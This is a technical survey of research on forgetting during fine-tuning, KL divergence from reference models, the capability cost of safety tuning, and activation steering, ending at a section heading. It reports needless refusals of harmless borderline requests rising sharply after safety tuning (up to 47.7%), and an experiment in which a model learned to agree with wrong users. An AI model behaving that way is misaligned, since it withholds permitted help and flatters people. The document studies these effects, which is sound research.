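An experiment on the chemistry task tested whether GRPO differs from ordinary SFT because it also learns from wrong answers, rather than because it uses on-policy data (answers from the model being trained). A method that trained only on the current model's correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from right and wrong answers written by other models, behaved like ordinary SFT. This suggests that on-policy data causes the difference.

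Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT trains on the starting model's own correct answers, which are samples from the always-correct distribution nearest to that model, yet it moved the models far from their starting point and caused severe forgetting. The likely reason is that SFT on a few samples per prompt makes those particular answers more probable without reproducing the full range of correct answers. A network can learn the whole distribution in the digit task, which has only ten possible answers, but this is much harder with long written answers.

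When Chen and colleagues had the model being trained write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT on those answers matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. They tested this on two Qwen models, with IFEval and MMLU.

### A theory with two kinds of behaviour

Chen and colleagues also offer a simple picture of why the training data matters so much. A model's outputs are a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions, one for old behaviour and one for the new task. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. If β is the share of old behaviour, SFT on new examples alone minimises KL(new data ‖ model). When the two behaviours do not overlap and the model already knows the new one perfectly, this equals

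$$-\ln(1-\beta)$$

A model that follows its old behaviour 75% of the time has a loss of 1.39 nats, and the loss falls to zero only when the old behaviour is gone. SFT removes the old behaviour even if the model has nothing new to learn, because keeping it never lowers the loss on the training data.

One analysis models reinforcement learning as minimising KL(model ‖ target), where old behaviour makes up a share α of the target and a share β of the model. The best solution has β = α, so none of the old behaviour is lost. Training could still distort the old behaviour, but the pressure to do so shrinks roughly as e^(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the old and new behaviours in standard deviations. That factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

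The comparison favours reinforcement learning from the start, because its target includes the old behaviour and the SFT data does not. A KL penalty can supply such a target, but Shenfeld and colleagues' language models forgot little without one, so these theorems don't explain their result. The theory also has no prompts. In a real model, chemistry answers and Python programs respond to different prompts, so they don't have to share a fixed amount of probability. Forgetting happens because the same weights produce both, and the mixture leaves this out.

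In Chen and colleagues' simulations, whether reinforcement learning or SFT caused more forgetting depended on how many behaviours the model could represent at a time. When it could represent only one, the model lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old behaviour under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under SFT. When it could represent two, it lost 0.12 under SFT and almost nothing under reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

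The theory is most useful for understanding replay, which mixes old data into the new training. If a share λ of the SFT examples shows old behaviour, the best solution keeps exactly that share of old behaviour. In reinforcement learning, replay doesn't change the best solution, but it puts old behaviour in nearly every small batch of samples. With 5% replay and batches of 64, at most about 4% of batches would contain none.

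### Penalties and replay in practice

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested replay and a KL penalty together. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 instruct models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or writing a headline, with only 1,000 examples per task. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices, in this case less than 0.5% of each model's size. They did not have the original training data, so they replayed ordinary web text instead. The penalty was the reverse KL on the new task, and they measured forgetting on the same six benchmarks as Shenfeld and colleagues.

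The table gives averages over the four model sizes. New-task gain is measured in BERTScore points, and a replay rate of 3 means three pieces of web text for every new example.

| Replay rate | Penalty strength β | Loss on old benchmarks | New-task gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
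| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The strongest penalty reduced forgetting largely because it kept the model from learning the new task. The weakest penalty nearly halved forgetting, while the gain on the new task rose slightly. Penalizing drift in one kind of text therefore protected skills in others, and not simply because the model had learned less. Replay alone cut forgetting by about two thirds, and adding the weak penalty cut it further. BERTScore can miss errors that matter, so the equal gains do not prove that the models did the new tasks equally well.

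Other experiments with penalties are less encouraging. Padmanabhan and colleagues added one while training on the news passages. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 37.2% in mathematics before training, 36.2% after training with the penalty and 23.9% after training without it, but it learned less of the news with the penalty. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the penalty recovered only 3 of the 25 points lost. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed instructions slightly worse with the penalty than without. A penalty can't help much when the training method already keeps the model close to its starting point, and when Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO, forgetting changed little except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

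Padmanabhan and colleagues had better results when they made KL the main objective. In their method, a frozen copy of the model reads the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained learns to make the same predictions without seeing the beginning, so it must store the information in its weights. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 44.2% on the news questions and 44.3% on hard mathematics. The best ordinary fine-tuning run with limited forgetting scored 36.3% and 45.2%. This method keeps the model close to a copy that has read the document, which is a more useful reference for learning new facts than a copy that has not.

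### Why drift on one task should affect another

Störk showed that if a model has fully learned an old task, the amount it forgets equals the forward KL on that task's data. Shenfeld and colleagues' claim therefore depends on whether KL on the new task tracks KL on old ones. This is plausible because the tasks share weights. In the digit task, the training steps that increased KL on digits more also pointed more in the direction that made the network worse at clothing.

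However, divergence on a new task doesn't always predict forgetting. Suppose two updates each produce 0.5 nats on the new task. One changes weights that the old task uses just as much and produces 0.5 nats there too, while the other changes weights that the old task hardly uses and produces only 0.005 nats. KL on new prompts can't distinguish these updates. It will predict forgetting well when the updates being compared have similar overlap with old skills, as they probably do when researchers repeat one task with different learning rates. It should do worse across different tasks, which is what Chen and colleagues found.

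How a model learned a skill also affects how much of it survives fine-tuning. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text about music and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some of the models had already seen part of the music text during pretraining. After the music training, all the models predicted music text about equally well, but those with earlier exposure kept more of that ability after the same chemistry training. A skill can therefore be more fragile in one model than in another even before the new training causes any drift.

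A higher learning rate or longer training increases both KL and forgetting, so the two would also correlate across training runs even if neither affected the other. The oracle labels are better evidence because they changed the target while the network could still reach full accuracy. But labels close to the network's existing outputs require smaller changes of every kind, so that experiment doesn't isolate KL as the cause. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the mechanism by which a larger KL on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

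Other researchers already use the claim as a premise. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which studies models that learn from their own outputs, assumes a "KL-forgetting law" and derives from it that a poorly matched teacher causes extra forgetting. The paper derives the extra KL exactly, but the step from KL to forgetting depends on the experiments above.

### From chemistry to alignment

The language models in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters, and the studies disagree about the effect of size. In Riemer and colleagues' runs without replay or a penalty, the smallest model lost 9.3 points and the largest lost 20.9, which left the largest slightly below the smallest model's starting score. Shenfeld and colleagues found much the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger models lost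 less. Nobody can confidently extrapolate from these results to the largest current models.

That last paper comes closest to studying alignment. It fine-tuned models on later tasks and plotted their safety and helpfulness scores against per-token KL from the model before fine-tuning. Both scores fell as KL grew. Chen and colleagues' two safety tests also measured how other training affects safety. These effects matter to anyone who fine-tunes an aligned model, but an alignment cost is the reverse, the effect of alignment training on a model's other abilities.

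The choice of reference model matters here because Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly removed skills that post-training had added. Across seven benchmarks, the more post-training had raised a model's score, the more fine-tuning tended to lower it, with correlations of 0.83, 0.98 and 0.94 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3-8B. Post-training had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning on news raised it to 53.9%. They conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Drift from an instruct model may therefore partly be a return to the base model in the strict sense, in which the model loses useful skills.

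Safety training can also require much larger changes than chemistry does. If a model refuses a certain kind of dangerous request only 1% of the time, making it always refuse takes at least 4.6 nats of reverse KL on those prompts. Training could confine this change to dangerous requests, which would preserve the model's other skills, even though a change this large should damage them if KL on the new task determines forgetting.

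## Divergence on harmful and on ordinary prompts after safety tuning

Developers use safety tuning to change how a model responds to harmful requests without changing its other responses. A single overall distance from the reference model can't show whether they succeeded, because it combines the wanted change with any unwanted one. It is more useful to measure the distance on harmful and ordinary prompts separately.

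### Two distances instead of one

The paired measurement uses a set of harmful prompts and a set of ordinary ones, and gives the average divergence from the reference model on each. If a share w of all the test prompts is harmful, the overall divergence is

$$w\,D_{\text{harmful}}+(1-w)\,D_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Suppose the reference model refuses 10% of harmful requests and 1% of ordinary ones, and that two safety methods change only how often it refuses. The last column averages over equal numbers of harmful and ordinary prompts.

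| | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary requests refused | Reverse KL, harmful | Reverse KL, ordinary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 100% | 1% | 2.30 nats | 0 | 1.15 nats |
| Method B | 80% | 34% | 1.36 nats | 0.93 nats | 1.15 nats |

Both methods have the same overall distance from the reference, but method A does exactly what its developers wanted, while method B still answers a fifth of the harmful requests and refuses a third of the ordinary ones. A different mix of prompts can make method B the closer one. If 90% of the test prompts are harmful, method A is 2.07 nats from the reference and method B is 1.32, so anyone choosing the closer model would pick B.

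A large divergence on harmful prompts is not a goal in itself. A model that already refuses 99% of harmful requests needs a divergence of only 0.01 nats to refuse them all, while a model that replaces one harmful answer with another can diverge a lot without becoming safer. Divergence on harmful prompts is therefore hard to interpret without a safety score, just as divergence on ordinary prompts is hard to interpret without a capability score.

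### Drift along the response

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Gemma and found that safety alignment mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. This fits Lin and colleagues' earlier finding that base and aligned models differ most at the start of an answer. Once a response begins "Sorry, I can't", a base model also tends to continue with a refusal, so the later tokens add little divergence.

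A safety-tuned model may have learned how to open a refusal without learning to avoid harmful content later in the response, so its safety depends on the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues proposed a loss for later fine-tuning that limits changes to the model's token probabilities at those early positions. This loss uses the aligned model as the reference, rather than the base model, and staying close to it preserves safety.

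*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used 200 unsafe responses to measure how strongly training had suppressed each token, up to position 128. Drift on the model's own refusals can't show how deep the safety goes, because those responses are already safe from the first word. Summed over the whole response, the paper's method suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as standard DPO did. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This is good evidence of deeper safety, but a method that made every long answer less likely would also score well, so the test should also be run on ordinary text.

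In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured divergence on both safety data and general data. They used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models earned four safety rewards, for assessing whether the request is safe, keeping harmful content out of the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and offering useful advice when refusing. The paper plots KL(aligned ‖ base) at each token position, where "base" means the reasoning model before safety training. Throughout the response, the divergence is high on safety data and very low on general data.

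Method A shows this pattern. However, each point on the curves averages only the responses long enough to reach that position, so the later part of each curve leaves out short refusals.

The capability scores are mostly consistent with the low curve. Averaged over five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 45.9 to 47.4, the 7-billion from 65.5 to 64.8, and the 14-billion from 73.4 to 73.8. The 7-billion model's average safety score more than doubled, from 44.0 to 92.8. But its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 competitive programming problems, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a net loss of ten problems. Some of that drop may be due to chance. The model's capability average fell by only 0.7 points because LiveCodeBench is one of five tests and scores on three of the others rose slightly.

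### What safety tuning cost earlier reasoning models

The "safety tax" that newer methods try to avoid got its name from *Safety Tax*, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned all the parameters of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen instruct model, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One dataset, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, contains long chains of reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and Math-500, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

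| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen instruct model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe but lowered its reasoning accuracy by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

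Huang and colleagues' results on two other reasoning models make the trade-off look less regular. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's GPQA score by 8 points without making it any safer (29.5% harmful answers before, 30.5% after). It lowered the score of a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only one point. SafeChain's answers came from another model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, and Huang and colleagues suggest that data closer to what a model would write itself does less damage. This is the same idea as training on the nearest correct answers, but the evidence is weak because SafeChain also reduced harmful answers less in the distilled model than in s1.1-32B.

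They measured capability and harmfulness but not drift, so these runs don't show whether the model that lost the most capability also drifted furthest on ordinary prompts. It probably did, because the training data contained no ordinary questions and so nothing in it kept the model from applying the short, fixed reasoning to mathematics too. Short reasoning is probably not the whole explanation, though, because *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other work in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off.

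### Methods that try to confine the change

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) restrict which weight changes safety training can make. Before training, they run general reasoning data through the model and record the inputs K that reach each weight matrix W. They then remove the part of every safety update Δ that would act on those inputs. If ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's output on that data stays the same. In practice, the data leaves few directions completely unused, so the method, called NSPO, also permits changes along directions that the data uses very little.

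Niu and colleagues also drop the usual KL penalty. Their training prompts are about safety, and on harmful requests the penalty pulls the model back towards a less safe reference. In effect, they limit drift only where they don't want the model to change. They report strong safety scores and almost no loss on seven capability tests.

Sun and colleagues use a milder correction. At each step, the software compares the safety gradient g_s with a reasoning gradient g_r, and changes the safety gradient only if the two conflict, which means that their dot product is negative. It then subtracts the part that works against reasoning:

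$$g_s'=g_s-\frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{g_r\cdot g_r}\,g_r$$

For example, if g_s is (3, −1) and g_r is (0, 2), the corrected gradient is (3, 0). The safety part of a very small step then does not harm reasoning, although larger steps still can. To keep more of the safety gradient, the software also selects the reasoning examples that conflict with it least, so the skills most at risk get the least protection. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on Math-500 with the correction and 90.6% without it. The correction therefore helps, but it accounts for only a small part of the difference from the losses in *Safety Tax*.

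Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, limit the change to a few words. They create a teacher that refuses nearly everything by adding a "refusal direction" to a model's activations, and find the 50 tokens whose probability this raises most consistently, such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful". They then train an unsteered copy on its own responses to 100 harmful requests, using the reverse KL from the teacher summed over only those 50 tokens. Applying the KL to the whole vocabulary instead lowered the average of Llama-3.2-3B's mathematics and coding scores from 44.9 to 41.1.

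The table shows results from Li and colleagues for their method and for their own runs of NSPO, when the software always takes the most probable token. Capability is an average over five tests, and the harmful answers are an average over seven. (Two of these averages come from the individual scores and differ slightly from the printed ones.)

| Model | Capability: start, NSPO, SafeSteer | Harmful answers: start, NSPO, SafeSteer |
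|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.7, 71.4, 71.4 | 2.9%, 1.2%, 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.9, 68.9, 69.2 | 4.6%, 4.7%, 1.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8, 63.2, 62.9 | 5.3%, 5.4%, 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.6, 63.1, 63.2 | 3.8%, 3.8%, 3.5% |

Every capability loss is below one point, but these models were fairly safe to begin with, and NSPO made three of the four no safer. A method that hardly changes a model will do it little damage, so a small loss is impressive only if safety also improves. SafeSteer did improve the safety of Qwen2.5-7B. Neither method had much effect on Llama-3-8B.

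The losses also depend on the decoding method. At a sampling temperature of 1, SafeSteer lowers Llama-3.2-3B's average score from 60.1 to 55.6, mostly because its score on hard mathematics drops from 35.4% to 23.8%. So training had changed the model's probabilities on ordinary problems, even though its top choices mostly stayed the same. Measuring KL divergence on those problems would probably have revealed the change.

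Li and colleagues looked for drift in the models' internal states, not their outputs. They took the last layer's state at the end of each of 300 ordinary prompts, reduced it to two dimensions and plotted it. The trained models' states overlapped almost completely with the originals', even for the Llama-3.2-3B model that lost 4.5 points. The plot covers only the moment before the response begins, and the steered teacher's huge shift would make any small shift hard to see on the same axes. The plot is therefore weak evidence that ordinary behaviour stayed the same.

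In *PolicyAlign*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) also train a model towards an altered copy of itself, but their copy has a written safety policy in its prompt. The model is not given the policy, and learns to respond as the copy does by minimising reverse KL on its own responses. The researchers train on requests that break the policy, keeping those where the policy changes the response most. They thus use divergence to find where the model ought to change. They report results for safety, refusals and capability, but not for drift from the original model.

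On Qwen2.5-7B, and on harder tests than Li and colleagues used, PolicyAlign reduced the average success rate of harmful requests from 31.5% to 7.0%, while the capability score rose from 43.8 to 44.6. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers generated from the same policy made the model about as safe (8.0%) but lowered its capability score to 38.0. NSPO did much better here than in the other comparison, with a success rate of 8.2% and a capability score of 43.6. Its near-zero loss of capability therefore also holds in a case where it greatly changed the model's behaviour.

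### Holding ordinary answers in place

Another approach puts the paired measurement straight into the training objective. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, train a model to keep refusing harmful requests while vectors added to its internal state disturb it. For ordinary prompts they add a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_v(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

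The original model, π_ref, writes the answer y, and π_v is the model in training with a perturbation v. By the chain rule, the sum is the forward KL divergence over complete answers. The term penalises the trained model for making the original model's answers to ordinary prompts less likely. It affects how the trained model handles harmful requests only through the weights that both kinds of prompt share.

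Forward KL is less sensitive than reverse KL to new refusals. If a model goes from refusing 1% of ordinary requests to refusing 30%, the forward KL is 0.31 nats and the reverse KL is 0.78. Forward KL is therefore a fairly weak safeguard against occasional needless refusals.

With the KL term, capability fell by 2.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.8 on both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each of the four competing methods lost more on Qwen and Llama, though the best of them lost only 0.1 points more on Llama. The method also gave the lowest average harmfulness, but the experiments don't isolate the KL term's contribution.

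The same kind of term can work in the opposite direction, preserving alignment while a model learns something new. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice to see whether they could keep a narrow change from spreading. Such training tends to make a model give bad answers on unrelated subjects too. To prevent this, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

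Simply mixing those examples into the training data slightly worsened the model's behaviour on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the narrow task. Among the methods plotted, the two best trade-offs came from DPO and from a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, measured on the same examples. One likely reason the KL penalty did well is that it trains the model to match the original's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas an example provides only a single answer. No method fully preserved the model's behaviour on general questions while also teaching it the narrow task.

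In a second experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user's own answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong. A KL penalty on examples about capital cities looked promising, though results varied widely between runs. The penalty prevented false agreement about greatest common divisors only when it was applied to examples on that topic. Penalising drift on one kind of prompt thus mainly protects behaviour on closely related prompts, as it did for InstructGPT.

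### Harmless requests that look harmful

Safety tuning is most likely to cause needless refusals on borderline prompts, which are harmless but contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. An ordinary test set contains very few of these. Suppose 20 of 1,000 ordinary prompts are borderline, and the model goes from refusing 5% of those to refusing half. The reverse KL is 0.83 nats on each of the 20, but the average over all 1,000 is only 0.017. The change would not show up at all on a test set of mathematics problems.

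The table compares capability with needless refusals for several of the methods above. The first two rows come from the same experiment and can be compared with each other. The other studies used different tests, so their figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model | Capability before and after | Needless refusals before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NSPO, Qwen2.5-7B (Wu and colleagues) | 43.8, 43.6 | 5.6%, 15.2% |
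| PolicyAlign, Qwen2.5-7B (Wu and colleagues) | 43.8, 44.6 | 5.6%, 11.2% |
| SAVeR², 7B (Sun and colleagues) | 65.5, 64.8 | 4.7%, 47.7% |
| Target-free alignment, Qwen2.5-7B (Chen and colleagues) | 79.4, 76.8 | 5.6%, 12.5% |
| Target-free alignment, Llama-3-8B (Chen and colleagues) | 63.9, 63.1 | 10.0%, 19.5% |

In every row, needless refusals at least roughly doubled, while capability changed by less than three points. The first two rows also count partial refusals. NSPO lowered scores on exam questions and mathematics by a fifth of a point, but it lowered compliance with borderline requests by nearly ten points, even though Chen and colleagues had included 1,000 borderline prompts in their training data. The competing methods refused even more often on both models shown.

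The SAVeR² result is the most extreme. Sun and colleagues later added a reward for recognising and answering harmless requests, which reduced needless refusals from 47.7% to 22.3% and lowered the safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. The safety scores in their main results match the version without that reward, so the model whose capability average barely changed also refused almost half of the harmless requests that looked harmful. The near-zero alignment tax calculated from that average does not include these refusals.

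Li and colleagues counted refusals on 805 plainly ordinary instructions. SafeSteer raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 4.0% on Qwen3-4B and from 1.4% to 2.7% on Qwen2.5-7B, and left it about the same on the Llama models. They counted any response containing phrases such as "not recommended" or "illegal" as a refusal, so some of these may be proper answers. The increases are small, but they occurred on the easiest prompts to get right and in the two models whose safety improved most.

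Borderline prompts therefore belong in a third set, where neither high nor low divergence is clearly good. The reference model may already refuse too much, as Llama-3-8B did on 10% of the borderline prompts before further training. Training it to keep its original answers would preserve those refusals, and correcting them would increase divergence.

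## Side effects of activation steering

Safety training can teach a model to respond differently to harmful and ordinary requests. Activation steering, in its basic form, adds the same vector to the model's internal state whatever the user asks. A vector that makes refusals more likely is therefore also active when someone asks for a recipe, so developers need to know how it affects ordinary requests. They often estimate this by measuring the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models on neutral text. This measure is useful for designing steering methods, but some important side effects barely affect it.

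### Steering strength and drift

The most common steering vector is a mean difference. Developers run the model on texts that show some behaviour and on texts that don't, average the internal state at one layer over each set, and subtract the second average from the first. They then scale the vector with a strength setting.

The same steering strength can have very different effects in different models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) scales the steering vector to the state it is added to, so a strength of 0.1 adds a vector a tenth as long as the state. That strength caused little drift in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B but about 100 times as much in Gemma-3-12B-it, so Sadeghi and Becker used a strength of 0.01 for Gemma.

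They measure drift on 200 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. After each sentence, they compute the forward KL between the next-token probabilities without and with steering, and they average the results to get K. The sentences are unrelated to the behaviour the vector is meant to change, so any drift on them counts as a side effect. When steering is weak, K grows with the square of its strength, as the Fisher approximation predicts.

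### Comparing directions at equal KL

Suppose two vectors of equal length both make a model more truthful, and one has twice the effect of the other. The stronger vector may have the better direction, or it may just disturb the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at equal drift, K, instead of equal length. They test each direction at six strengths and estimate its effect at a shared value of K, interpolating along the square root of K because that grows roughly in proportion to strength. For example, if a direction has an effect of 0.3 at K = 0.0004 and 0.6 at K = 0.0016, its estimated effect at K = 0.0009 is 0.45, because the square root of 0.0009 is 0.03, halfway between 0.02 and 0.04.

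They used this comparison to ask whether the best direction for detecting a concept is also the best for producing it. Researchers often assume so, and steer with a probe, a direction that they found by training a detector. Sadeghi and Becker built a family of directions that runs from a probe to the mean difference Δμ:

$$w_\lambda\;\propto\;(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Σ_W describes how much the internal states vary among texts of the same kind, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a probe, which puts less weight on directions where that variation is large. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain mean difference.

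In all three models, and for both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best. For truthfulness, steering was measured by how much it widened the gap in log probability between the true answer and the most likely false one. At equal K, the best probe widened the gap only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. The probe caused less drift for its length, so the same K allowed a steering vector 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. At equal length, the probe would have compared even less favorably.

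For sentiment, some directions between the two ends steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. Most of this seems to have come from the choice of texts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering, the advantage disappeared in two of the three models. A shared drift budget makes the comparison fairer, but the result can still depend on the data used to build each vector.

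The KL budgets in these experiments were very small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. The general KL bound implies that at most about 4 percentage points of next-token probability moved on an average sentence. The bound would be much looser for a long answer, because KL adds up over the tokens.

### How CANS spends a drift budget

The comparison at equal KL ranks existing directions, whereas *CANS* uses the drift budget to construct the intervention. It multiplies the output of feed-forward neuron j, a single number that one part of a layer computes, by a coefficient α_j. A coefficient of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged.

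The first step estimates how much each neuron contributes to the wanted behaviour. For safety, the unmodified model writes 256 refusals, and the software marks the first words in each one that signal refusal, such as "not ethical". It then computes g_j, the rate at which the log probability of the marked words rises as α_j increases. For toxicity, the marked words are toxic, and the method makes them less likely.

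The second step estimates how changing each neuron would affect neutral text. The unmodified model writes four continuations of up to 64 tokens for each passage taken from WikiText-2. For each continuation, the software computes how fast the total log probability of the continuation changes with α_j and squares the result. The average of these squares is F_j, the Fisher information for that neuron. Changing α_j alone by a small amount Δ_j produces a forward KL of about ½F_jΔ_j². *CANS* ignores interactions between neurons because storing a value for every pair would take far too much memory.

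The third step chooses the changes that add most to the wanted behaviour within a drift budget ε:

$$\max_{\Delta}\ \sum_j g_j\Delta_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_j (F_j+\lambda)\,\Delta_j^2\le\varepsilon$$

Here λ is a small constant, different from the λ in the family of directions above, that prevents huge changes to neurons whose F_j is near zero. The problem has an exact solution, so it needs no training:

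$$\Delta_j=c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j+\lambda}$$

where c is the number that uses up the whole budget. Suppose two neurons contribute equally to the wanted behaviour, with g = 1 for both, but F + λ is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. With a budget of 0.1, the solution raises the first coefficient to 1.4 and the second to 1.1, for a total gain of 0.5. Raising both equally would use up the budget at 1.2 each, with a gain of only 0.4.

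For safety and toxicity, *CANS* then limits every coefficient to between 0.25 and 1.75. Without this limit, the largest budget would have moved some coefficients in Qwen3-4B by more than 20, far outside the range where the approximations hold. Finally, the software multiplies the coefficients into the model's weights, so the steered model runs as fast as the original.

The table shows the strongest steering that *CANS* reached in each case. The first figure in each cell is the rate of unwanted behaviour: successful harmful requests, prompts that led to toxic text, or untruthful answers. The second is capability, the average score on MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval. "Gradient only" is a simpler version that uses g_j but not F_j.

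| Behaviour and model | Unmodified | Fine-tuning | Gradient only | *CANS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.00%, 68.87 | 2.75%, 65.07 | 1.25%, 60.31 | 1.00%, 65.31 |
| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 15.50%, 74.48 | 8.00%, 74.12 | 1.50%, 71.55 | 1.75%, 73.37 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 37.33%, 36.48 | 17.83%, 34.64 | 17.00%, 36.15 | 16.50%, 37.89 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.17%, 74.48 | 4.50%, 73.91 | 4.33%, 72.77 | 1.00%, 74.96 |
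| Untruthful answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.75%, 73.07 | 12.00%, 71.53 | 3.25%, 68.77 | 0.75%, 73.01 |
| Untruthful answers, Qwen3-4B | 32.50%, 74.79 | 28.75%, 73.48 | 30.00%, 74.39 | 29.75%, 74.90 |

On Qwen3-4B, *CANS* cut successful harmful requests from 15.50% to 1.75% and lowered capability by 1.11 points. On Llama-3.1, it nearly eliminated untruthful answers and lowered capability by 0.06 points, the equivalent of one question on one of the three tests. H-Neurons, an earlier method that turns down a small set of neurons linked to false answers, reduced untruthful answers slightly further, to 0.25%, but lowered capability by 17.42 points. But safety steering lowered Llama-3's capability by 3.56 points, and no method reduced Qwen's untruthful answers much.

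*CANS* kept more capability than the gradient-only version in every row, which suggests that the Fisher cost protects capability. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Fisher cost, though, because the gradient-only version also changes a fixed number of neurons by the same amount, whereas *CANS* gives every neuron its own coefficient.

Two of the behaviour scores could also miss unwanted changes. The answers that *CANS* promotes as truthful include "I don't know", and the test measures only truthfulness, so some of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer more often. The capability average also includes no test of needless refusals. Such refusals often rose after safety tuning while capability scores hardly changed, and steering towards refusal could easily have the same effect.

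### Does KL on neutral text track capability?

*CANS* also directly tests the link between drift and capability. It ranks the neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by F_j, then doubles the outputs of 8,000 neurons from one part of the ranking at a time. Interventions that caused more KL on the WikiText continuations also tended to lower capability more. *CANS* reports that the two are correlated but gives no coefficient, so the strength of the correlation is unclear.

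Every intervention in this test was of the same kind, and none was meant to improve anything. The test is good evidence that doubling the neurons that matter most for ordinary text does more damage than doubling others, but much weaker evidence that, of two useful steering methods, the one with the lower KL will keep more capability.

The budget experiments suggest a weaker link between drift and capability loss. In the safety experiments on Qwen3-4B, raising the drift budget roughly 80-fold, from about 0.021 to 1.67, cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 10.00% to 1.75%, while capability fell by only 0.68 points. In this range, developers could allow much more drift on neutral text with little loss in test scores.

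The type of neutral text seems to matter less than one might expect. Replacing WikiText with prompts from an instruction-following dataset gave similar results, and WikiText did slightly better in some cases, even though one of the capability tests measures instruction following. This suggests many of the neurons that support ordinary prose also support other tasks.

### Limiting drift on the steered prompt, or training the model to tolerate steering

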